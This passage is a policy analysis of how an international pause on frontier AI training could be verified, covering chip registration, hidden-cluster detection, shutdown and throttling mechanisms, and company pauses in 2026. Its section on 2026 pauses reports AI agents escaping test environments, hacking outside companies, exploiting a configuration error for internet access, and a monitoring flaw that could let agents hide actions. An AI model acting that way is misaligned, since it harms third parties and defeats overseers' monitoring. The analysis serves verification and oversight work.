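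A related weakness is that auditors need the company's permission. METR could investigate Anthropic only because Anthropic let it in, and according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. A company could cooperate while the findings were harmless and withdraw when an audit threatened a training run. Bank examiners, by contrast, have legal access without the bank's consent.

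### Setting thresholds now and acting later

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, responded to the same open letter with a more cautious plan that wouldn't slow anything down yet. The government would first work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and researchers to serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer, or helping society withstand its effects.

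The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Department of Commerce, would write the thresholds with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and outside evaluators. The Institute for Progress wants the office to have at least $84 million a year. It hasn't proposed numbers for the thresholds, and crossing one would trigger only "consideration" of a response.

The Institute for Progress plan would put the freed-up computation to uses similar to those given minimum shares by the AI Futures Project. The two groups disagree mostly about how much evidence should come before pacing. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, and its members disagree about whether to begin now. Fist, Khan and colleagues summarize the Institute for Progress plan in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They say they aren't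 sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, and they want measures that would be worth having even if automated research turns out to be harmless.

An if-then rule of this kind could attract people who disagree about how fast AI will progress, because someone who expects no sudden acceleration can accept a threshold they think nobody will reach. The weakness is that the government has to notice when a company reaches it, possibly within weeks. In August, the Institute for Progress could cite independent tests by Epoch AI that showed no recent speedup. But METR's later finding of a doubling came from inside a company and drew on models that the public couldn't use.

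The Institute for Progress wants companies to publish this kind of information, including how much of their research AI systems carry out and how capable their internal models are. But it recommends against requiring this by law, and would reserve legal requirements mainly for risk management, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It would also place government staff inside the companies. Unless those staff had a legal right to see the internal measurements, a company approaching a threshold could decide whether the government found out.

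## Finding and registering chips already sold

Inspectors can enforce a training limit only on clusters they know about. The MIRI draft therefore requires governments, within 120 days, to find nearly all the AI chips in their territory, list them, and bring them into monitored sites.

### The 16-chip rule

The rule covers any set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so an owner can keep two servers in a building without telling anyone, but a third brings all three under the rule. Chips in different buildings count as one cluster if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if the owner networks them to work on the same job. Scher and colleagues also set a limit on total memory, to make it harder to split an illegal training run among many small clusters.

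Each government would submit a register of these clusters, listing their locations, chip types, quantities, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that owners could not report chips as scrapped and keep them.

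Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. A lower limit would be safer but harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect even 16 to be challenging, but they say the limit might have to come down to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, says in a note that the limit is twice what the book describes as clearly safe.

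At 40% utilization, the largest cluster that escapes registration can do this much in a year:

16 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP

That is a fifth of the draft's main ceiling but twice its limit on post-training. An owner could download an existing model and train it past the post-training limit in six months, on chips that nobody has to register. This would be illegal, but the register wouldn't help anyone notice it.

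The gap gets larger if many small clusters can train one model together. Five hundred of them would contain 8,000 chips and perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The draft would treat them as one cluster because they work on the same job, but inspectors would first have to discover that they do.

### Why finding old chips is the hardest part

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, try to work out how small a cluster can get before enforcement stops working. They start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This gives governments three jobs: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, making sure new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips elsewhere.

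For each job they look for an "enforcement breaking point", the amount of computation below which a policy no longer works. This matters because an agreement has to cover smaller and smaller clusters as algorithms improve.

As the limit is lowered, the search for hidden chips fails first, at around 10,000 H100-equivalents. The paper finds no clear point at which control over monitored chips would fail. Inspectors watch each chip where it is and can cut the building's power as a last resort, so a lower limit mostly makes monitoring more expensive. Control over new chips should also keep working well because so few companies make them. Secret chip factories could become a problem at much lower limits, but they would still be easier to find than the clusters that mattered at that point.

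Koopmanschap and Barten then compare eight proposals. Four set numerical limits: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a "pause button" plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. The other four describe ways to verify an agreement and leave the limits open. They come from teams led by Akash Wasil, Ben Harack and Mauricio Baker, and from Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024).

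MIRI's limits are the strictest. Al Ramiah's plan bans training above 10²⁵ FLOP, and Miotti's and Aguirre's plans ban it above 10²⁷. Miotti and Aguirre would also require licences for clusters above a certain speed, roughly that of 100 H100s for Miotti and 1,000 for Aguirre.

Seven of the eight plans include a register of chip locations, but only the MIRI draft would move chips into monitored sites. Al Ramiah's and Aguirre's plans contain no measures for finding hidden chips. That is a serious omission, because without a search the register contains only the chips that owners choose to declare.

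New chips are easier to register than those already sold because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, they come from fewer than 20 factories. Inspectors can record each new chip before it ships and then track it. Nobody put the chips already sold on a central list when they left the factory, and some owners have since resold, moved or smuggled them.

The accounting also has to be very accurate. With about 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025, governments would need to account for 99.5% of them to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000, and 99.95% to rule out one of 10,000. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so old chips would still matter even as the rapidly growing stock makes them a smaller share of the total.

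### Sales records and declarations

The search would start with several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies such as Dell and Supermicro that build servers with the chips. Tax filings can help too, since a business that deducts the cost of its chips normally has to list them as assets.

Public information already shows who has most of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI matched 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million or so were with a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a closer search would leave around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of that size would be enough for ten reference runs at once.

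Governments with access to invoices should be able to count chips more accurately than Epoch AI can, but small bookkeeping mistakes still matter at this scale. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error in how it subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, according to its *Changelog*. The error had added about a million H100-equivalents that didn't exist.

Sales records also identify who bought a chip, but often not where it is now. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers gives locations but covers only 15% of the same 20.2 million chips. For the rest, governments would mostly rely on owners to declare their clusters.

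Declarations should work well for the big cloud companies, which own most of the chips and couldn't plausibly deny it. They work badly for owners who want to hide something, and no government would accept another's declarations without checking them. Scher and colleagues propose comparing declarations with sales records and interviewing the technicians who build and run data centers. They also propose protecting whistleblowers and paying people to hand in chips, including broken ones that someone might otherwise repair.

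### Spotting a data center from outside

Large clusters use a lot of electricity, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Satellites can see the cooling equipment this requires, but this clue disappears as clusters get smaller. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis with the dates by which Scher and colleagues want clusters of each size registered.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Data centers at least this large, worldwide | Target date |
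|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335–1,325 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000–30,000 | Day 100 |

The counts come from a 2023 study and include data centers of every kind, most of which have no AI chips. Clusters of between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents have until the second year in this timetable, which conflicts with the draft's own 120-day deadline for all covered clusters.

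The 10,000 figure depends heavily on one test. Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centers in satellite images detected every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Scher and colleagues are similarly optimistic about finding 10,000 chips but unsure about 1,000.

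Electricity records provide a separate check because AI clusters draw power steadily day and night, but aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too. The United States has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody has secretly turned it into a data center. An owner can also stay out of a utility's records by generating power on site.

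Other signals help less with the initial search. The heavy data traffic of a training run stays inside the cluster, so monitoring the cluster's outside connections would reveal little of it. Seismic sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion.

All of this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape detection, although this would be difficult at the upper end.

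### Counting the chips and moving them

In principle, a chip could report its location by answering signals from servers in known places, because the delay limits how far away it can be. The chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and H100s contain such a key. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that it is secure against a capable government, and anyone who extracted it could make another chip answer in the first one's place. They think secure versions are at least two years away, and adding one to an existing chip requires physical access, so someone has to find the chip first.

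For chips without secure location features, one proposal recommends methods that governments could use now. Each country would report which data centers contain AI chips, count the chips, and keep a registry of their owners and locations. Foreign inspectors would visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is there. Cameras and perimeter controls would make it hard to remove chips between visits.

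Inspectors can detect missing chips without checking every one. If 1% of a site's registered chips are missing, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, even at a very large site. Random checks can't find chips that were never registered, so the sales records remain essential.

Scher and Thiergart also want to reduce the number of sites to monitor. Under the MIRI draft, clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with added security. Clusters below 1,000 would move to larger monitored sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Finding the large clusters might take days or weeks, but the moves could take longer because the monitored sites may not have enough room. In the United States, the government would have to compensate owners if it seized their chips.

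Some of this work could start before any treaty. Scher and Thiergart suggest closely tracking H100 resales and offering tax incentives to universities and startups that put their chips in large data centers.

After the move, people would still legally own loose chips in groups of 16 or fewer, and someone could buy enough of them to build a larger cluster. Under the draft, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to watch for this, partly because Scher and colleagues don't expect many loose chips to remain.

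### How good the paper trail is

Smuggling into China is a good test of whether equipment this expensive always leaves a paper trail, because the smugglers had a strong reason to avoid leaving one.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000, most of them from two cases that have not been proven in court. In one, US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to Bloomberg, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

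In both cases, the records identified a company but didn't show where the chips were. In Megaspeed's case, they indicate that about 50,000 chips are missing.

More than half of Epoch AI's median estimate consists of chips that appear in no public case. Epoch AI infers them by assuming that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of the diverted chips, though it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It checks the result against the market inside China, where sellers advertise fairly openly. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings on three Chinese websites, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024. It warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

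Customs records have gaps too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Researchers could spot this mismatch because China recorded the imports. A government hiding chips to evade a treaty would presumably leave them out of its customs records.

The claim is mostly right about the first sale of a large batch of chips but much less reliable about where the chips are years later. Its accuracy also depends on who is looking. Selling these chips isn't illegal inside China, so the Chinese government could probably find many of them if it wanted to, but American inspectors would have to decide whether to believe its count.

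**Stockpiling before a ban** would leave better records, since the purchases would still be legal. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier export rules, and China bought almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the United States restricted it in April 2025. But unused chips in a warehouse draw no power and give off no heat, so if the buyer lied about them, satellites and electricity records wouldn't help find them.

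Countries can stockpile components as well. Epoch AI finds that Huawei supplements Chinese-made memory with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Inspectors who looked only at current supplies would therefore underestimate how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects that, even with the extra memory, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Military sites and states that refuse

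Governments will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into data centers that run classified networks. Scher and Thiergart see this as one reason to track chips instead of data centers, since inspectors could then ignore the many military sites that have no AI chips. This doesn't help with military sites that do have AI chips, and Scher and Thiergart advise governments not to put AI data centers in sensitive military facilities.

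Militaries are also well placed to hide a cluster. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts. The US Navy has at least 100 nuclear reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so the Navy could power such a cluster without using the public grid.

The MIRI draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites if the Executive Council approves them. But the Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own bases. In the earlier version, a 15-member council could approve an inspection by majority vote. That was a better rule for inspections, though perhaps one the two countries would be less willing to sign.

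A state that stays outside the agreement won't provide declarations, utility records or access to its airspace. Other governments would have to rely on satellites, spies and the records of companies that sold it chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a know-your-customer scheme, which requires sellers to identify their buyers. Export controls could stop a refusing state from importing more chips, but they wouldn't remove the ones it already had.

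Such a state might also try to hide chips in unusual locations. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. The cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts, which an undersea cable could deliver, and seawater would cool it. Satellites probably wouldn't detect the heat except in shallow, calm water.

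Repairs would be a much bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run about every three hours. Technicians can't reach a failed part inside a sealed capsule on the seabed, so the owner would need many spare chips and connections. Construction would also be hard to hide, because only perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other governments can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to put a secret cluster underground or disguise it as an ordinary industrial building.

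## Switching off, locking or replacing installed chips

Once inspectors have found a cluster, governments have to decide what to do with it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists three activities that authorities might need to restrict: training, post-training and inference. Which ones they need to restrict depends on what developers have already built. Stopping training may be enough if nobody has trained a dangerous model yet. If somebody has, a government would need to control inference, because a rule about training would come too late.

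Cutting the power stops all three activities at once. More selective methods let the chips keep serving customers, but most of them need equipment that existing chips don't have. The times in the first two rows are rough estimates.

| Method | Works on chips already in use? | Time to act | How an inspector confirms it | Inference revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting power and sealing equipment | Yes | Minutes to hours | Power meters, seals, heat images | All |
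| Disconnecting servers from each other | Yes | Minutes by software, days or weeks by removing cables | Looking at the cables, testing the links | Some, mostly from the largest models |
| Licences that expire | Only in a weak form | Whatever time is left on the licence | Withholding licences from a sample of chips | None while licences arrive |
| Throttling | Clock speed only | Under a millisecond after the trigger | Timed test programs | Up to about 80% |
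| Replacement with inference-only chips | No | Probably years | Factory inspections and a chip census | Little, if the new chips work well |

### Cutting the power

A shutdown needs no new technology. The operator saves the state of any running job, turns off the servers and opens the circuit breakers. Large data centers have batteries and usually generators, so inspectors would have to disconnect those as well as the grid supply. They would then put tamper-evident seals on the breakers, server racks and loading doors. The seals would show if someone had turned the power back on, but they wouldn't prevent it. Removing the power supplies and storing them elsewhere would slow a restart.

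A dark site is also the easiest kind to check, because even 1,000 chips running secretly would draw about a megawatt in a building that should need power only for lights and alarms. The remaining risk is that the owner moves the chips elsewhere, which is why the seals and chip counts matter.

The drawback of a shutdown is its cost. If an H100-equivalent earns, say, $2 an hour, turning off 100,000 would cost their owner $4.8 million a day, and turning off 15 million would cost about $260 billion a year, before counting the losses of businesses that depend on them. So a shutdown looks more suitable for an emergency, or for one owner who has broken the rules, than for a decade-long worldwide pause. Barnett and colleagues describe a "last-minute wake-up" plan in which governments respond to an acute emergency first and set up long-term monitoring afterwards. Under that long-term system, the chips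 could stay off or owners could run approved work on them.

Sealed chips also remain usable. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the concern that computing power left idle under an agreement could make AI progress very fast once the agreement ended.

### Disconnecting the servers

Large training runs stop if the chips can't exchange results. The chips calculate in parallel during each training step, but every chip has to share its results with the others before the next step can start, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Inference needs much less communication between chips. A server can answer a customer without exchanging data with other servers, as long as the whole model fits in its memory.

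Inspectors could therefore have the operator remove the switches and cables between servers and leave each server with a slow connection to the outside. This works on any chip. It would also be a physical way to enforce the AI Futures Project's stopgap rule that all computation go to inference. Inspectors would want the cables removed because an operator can disable a network through software in minutes but can re-enable it just as fast. Barnett and colleagues include chip kill switches and limits on the links between chips in their list of data center controls. They give these controls their highest readiness grade, meaning that there are no technological hurdles.

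A server with eight H100s, disconnected from other servers, performs about 10²³ FLOP a year at 40% utilization. It would take a year to reach the post-training limit in the MIRI draft and ten years to reach the main ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Newer hardware is harder to limit this way. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips inside a single rack, with a combined speed of roughly 180 H100s. If inspectors removed only the cables between racks, one rack could still pass the main ceiling in about five months.

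How much revenue the owner loses depends on the size of the models. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, so it doesn't fit at 8 bits per weight, but at 4 bits it takes up about 335 gigabytes and fits easily. Much larger models would not run on one such server, and companies would lose the efficiency of spreading a model over many servers.

The connection to customers is a weak point because it can also carry training traffic. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that advances in distributed training, which joins small groups of chips over slow links, would let large runs continue on small untracked clusters. An owner could use the same methods to get around a cut network. A cap on outside traffic would help, because serving text needs little bandwidth. A server that writes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second sends about 40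 kilobytes per second. At that rate, sending a trillion 8-bit weights once would take around 290 days. The margin would be much thinner in practice, because distributed training sends compressed updates and sends them less often, and the cap would have to leave room for customers to upload documents and images.

### Licences that expire

Under a licence system, a chip runs only while someone keeps giving it permission. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a circuit on the chip generates a random number and the owner sends it to a licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the circuit checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the silicon. Each licence requires a new 128-bit number, so the owner can't reuse old licences.

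The paper's calculations assume that every chip has about a thousand of these circuits, each getting two licences a day. An owner who wanted to run the chip without permission would have to defeat the circuits one by one. If each licence lasted half a day, the authority could stop every chip, anywhere in the world, within about 12 hours by issuing no new licences.

Nobody can add these circuits to a chip that has left the factory. A weaker version might work on installed chips, because Nvidia's AI training chips already contain secure cryptographic modules (CNAS, 2024). Nvidia could in principle release new firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) that runs only with a licence. But someone would have to install it on every chip, and an owner who planned to cheat would keep the old version. Scher and Thiergart's doubts about whether the H100's secret key is safe from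 a capable government also apply here. Barnett and colleagues give hardware-based controls of this general kind their lowest readiness grade, meant for methods without a working prototype.

Inspectors could test the system by withholding licences from a random sample of chips and checking that those chips stop. Owners would lose no revenue as long as the licences arrived, but a technical failure or cyberattack at the licensing authority could stop every chip at once.

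A basic licence also applies to a chip whatever job it is doing, so a licensed chip can train a model as easily as it can serve customers. A regulator could use licences to punish an owner for an illegal training run but would have to detect the run some other way.

### Throttling

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) look for ways to slow a chip without shutting it off. They focus mainly on cases where an AI agent may be misbehaving but nobody is sure how serious the problem is. A full shutdown would also stop harmless work on the same chip. Slowing the agent down would give people time to investigate.

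They tested the idea on a simulated Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, using typical calculations from models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. They restricted one part of the chip at a time, to as little as an eighth of its normal capacity or speed, and measured how much performance fell. They did this separately for the two phases of inference. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time and often waits for data from memory.

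Shrinking the L2 cache, fast memory that the whole chip shares, cut prefill performance by as much as 80% but barely affected decoding. When the cache took eight times as long to respond, decoding performance fell by 80% and prefill performance barely changed. Ma and Forzani settled on four controls: the size, response time and bandwidth of the L2 cache, and the rate of access to a smaller memory inside each processing unit. They rejected one way of shrinking the cache because performance didn't fall steadily as the cache got smaller.

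The four controls would add fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements to a chip with tens of billions of transistors. After a change, performance settles within 5,000 to 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a tenth of a millisecond on an A100. Checking that the command to throttle is genuine would probably take longer.

The simulations covered only inference. Training uses large matrix calculations much like those in prefill, so a smaller cache would probably slow training while barely affecting decoding. That would be useful to a regulator, but an 80% cut in speed is far too small to enforce a training limit. At a fifth of their normal speed, 100,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours instead of seven. Keeping them below that total for a year would require slowing them more than a thousandfold.

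The cache controls need new circuits, so only future chips could have them. Existing chips can run at lower clock speeds. In the simulation, cutting the clock speed of the chip's internal network to an eighth reduced prefill performance by 87%. But the owner normally controls that setting, so an inspector who confirms with a timed test program that a chip is slow can't be sure it will stay slow after the inspection.

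### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other universities published a working paper that proposes replacing the installed chips. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Governments would register the vast majority of existing chips and verify that nobody was training on them. As the new chips arrived, owners would retire the old ones. The pause would last about ten years and include both the United States and China.

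The factories would stay open, unlike in Krueger's proposal, and people could go on using existing models.

An inference-only chip leaves out operations that training requires. In training, a chip runs the model forward, works backward to calculate how each weight should change, and writes the new weights to memory. Inference needs only the forward part. Holliday adds that manufacturers could set up the chips to run only models that had passed a safety standard. Barnett and colleagues give inference-only hardware their middle readiness grade, which means they expect it to take significant effort but don't consider it speculative.

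The most literal way to limit a chip to approved models is to build one into its circuits. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday give this example in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an op-ed that Mint ran in English. Taalas, a company in Toronto, already makes a chip with a built-in model. Its HC1 contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose 8 billion weights are etched into read-only memory so that software can't change them. According to AI Central's *Hardwired*, Taalas claims that the HC1 writes about 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, on about 200 watts.

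AMD has since agreed to buy Taalas. Researchers at Chinese institutes and the chip company Cambricon proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), so interest in the approach extends beyond North America. Frontier models are much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, though. At the HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips.

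A less rigid design would stay programmable but have a lot of memory and little arithmetic capacity. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that a GPU uses only a single-digit percentage of its arithmetic capacity during decoding. A chip made for decoding could therefore leave most of that capacity out. Training on such chips would still be possible, but expensive. If each chip had a twentieth of an H100's arithmetic speed, a reference run would take 2 million of them instead of 100,000 H100s. Companies would also need other chips for prefill, and those would need the arithmetic speed that makes a chip good for training.

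Hardwired chips have a different gap, which is that an owner may still be able to alter the model. The HC1 also contains some rewritable memory, which can hold adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how the main model behaves. An owner could train an adapter on a few hidden chips of the old kind and then run the altered model on a whole fleet of approved ones. Regulators could ban adapters, but then nobody could use them to repair a flaw in the approved model. Falk AI's *AI baked into silicon* reports that Taalas can put a new model into silicon in roughly two months by changing two of the chip's hundred or so metal layers, but Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* points out that this only helps with chips still at the factory.

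Analysts who spoke to Network World doubted that many companies would want a chip tied to one model, since a better model would make both obsolete. The op-ed in Mint reasonably answers that the chips would go out of date much more slowly if nobody trained new frontier models. Owners would still have to write off their old chips. At the H100's release price, 15 million H100-equivalents would cost about $510 billion. The actual loss would be smaller, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar and older ones have lost value.

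### The years before the new chips arrive

The plan is hardest at the beginning, because until there are enough inference-only chips, the world will depend on the old ones, and only registration and inspection will prevent their owners from training on them. Chipmakers added roughly 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025. At that rate, matching the 20 million or so sold by the end of that year would take about a year and a half, plus the time needed to design the new chips and convert production. More efficient designs could shorten this.

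Fithian says the verification tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. He argues that this matters less than it might seem because a violation would have to be enormous. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months, and says it would be very hard for a company to do that while pretending to use all its chips for something else.

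This argument is weaker for the largest companies. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 100,000 was about 6% of its total. On Epoch AI's figures, China had around 2 million at that time, including smuggled chips. That is roughly equal to OpenAI's total, although Fithian says China has less hardware than OpenAI.

He is also describing what it would take to surpass today's frontier with today's methods. If one existing cluster were enough for superintelligence, a violation would require only that cluster. The op-ed accepts that the length of the pause depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given model halved every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips now would take about 100 after ten years. The estimate of "about ten years" therefore depends as much on how algorithms improve as on the chips.

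Mint's op-ed also concedes that countries might not keep up a pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and that the owners of approved models could become monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position. It suggests that some training-capable chips could stay in use at internationally governed "scientific preserves", for research that everyone could inspect. The phase-out would therefore be incomplete, and these sites would need monitoring for as long as the pause lasted.

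### How quickly companies stopped in 2026

A company that wants to stop training doesn't need any of this equipment. OpenAI paused training on its own clusters several times in 2026, and Anthropic withdrew its best models from customers at short notice.

In the first case, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers had access to Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. *The Law of Stop* (2026) recounts that Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it couldn't separate its users by nationality. The withdrawal stopped inference for customers but did not stop training. Anyone with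 an account could see that the models were gone, but not whether Anthropic was still running them internally. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1.

OpenAI first paused its model training after disclosing on July 21 that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the pause.

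Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says the pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), 80,000 Hours calls this an expensive decision but doubts that companies can keep making such decisions while their rivals catch up. OpenAI later released Astra even though the testers had told it they couldn't determine whether the model was safe.

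The best-documented pause came in September, when OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal inference on those models resumed on October 1. Some chips stayed in use during the pause because OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. It would have been hard to distinguish this pause from ordinary work using satellite images or power readings.

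These episodes are good evidence that an owner can stop training quickly and start again within days or weeks. But the evidence that training stopped comes from OpenAI, and no outside body verified it. OpenAI disclosed the October 1 restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that disclosure, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had described weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

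## Checking that a running data center is not training

During OpenAI's September pause, some of its chips kept running, and nobody outside the company could tell permitted work from forbidden work. An international pause would create the same problem on a far larger scale. A complete shutdown would be very expensive, and both the MIRI draft and the hardwired pause would let people keep using existing models. Inspectors would therefore have to verify that a cluster running at full power day and night is doing only inference.

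### How training looks from outside

Training and inference both run the model forward. Training also runs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and then updates the weights. Large training runs repeat this cycle about once a second, on all their chips at the same time.

| | Training a large model | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The weights plus the planned changes to them and a running record of past changes, often about 16 bytes per weight | One or two bytes per weight, plus working memory for each conversation |
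| Links between chips | Every chip shares large updates with the others at each step | Heavy traffic only among the few chips that share a copy of the model |
| Power draw | Rises and falls across the cluster about once a second | Many overlapping requests, with no steady rhythm |
| Data leaving the site | Very little until the end, then a large file of weights | A steady stream of text |

Training and serving users differ most in how much communication they need. Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens a month in 2025. Spread over 3 million H100-equivalents, that is around 6,000 tokens, or about 25 kilobytes of text, per second for every hundred chips. The fast cables that join server racks for training carry about 400 gigabytes per second, over ten million times as much.

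Reinforcement learning blurs all of these differences, because most of its computation goes to making and scoring the model's attempts at a task, which is inference. Only the weight updates look like training, and they can happen on different chips in a different building. A data center could therefore do most of the computation for a training run without performing a backward pass. So inspectors need to confirm both that a site is running inference and that it is the inference its owner declared.

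### How small a diversion matters

Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s secretly uses 1% of them for training, for a year, at 40% utilization:

1,000 chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is more than twelve times the MIRI draft's ceiling for a training run and above the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the EU's additional requirements begin. Inspectors who could account for 99% of the site's computation might still miss it. The same calculation gives the error they could accept at this site under different limits.

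| Most hidden training in a year | Equivalent number of H100s | Share of the site that can go unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 8% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 800 | 0.8% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI ceiling) | 80 | 0.08% |
| 10²³ FLOP (MIRI post-training limit) | 8 | 0.008% |

The last row means finding one eight-chip server among 12,500. At a site with a million chips, the acceptable percentages would be ten times smaller.

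Measurements of a site's total computation are unlikely to be that exact, but inspectors don't need an exact total if they can recognize forbidden work. As with missing chips, if 1% of the work is forbidden, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of catching some of it. If the share is 0.08%, inspectors need about 3,700 checks, or ten a day for a year. At 0.008%, they need about 37,000, or roughly a hundred a day.

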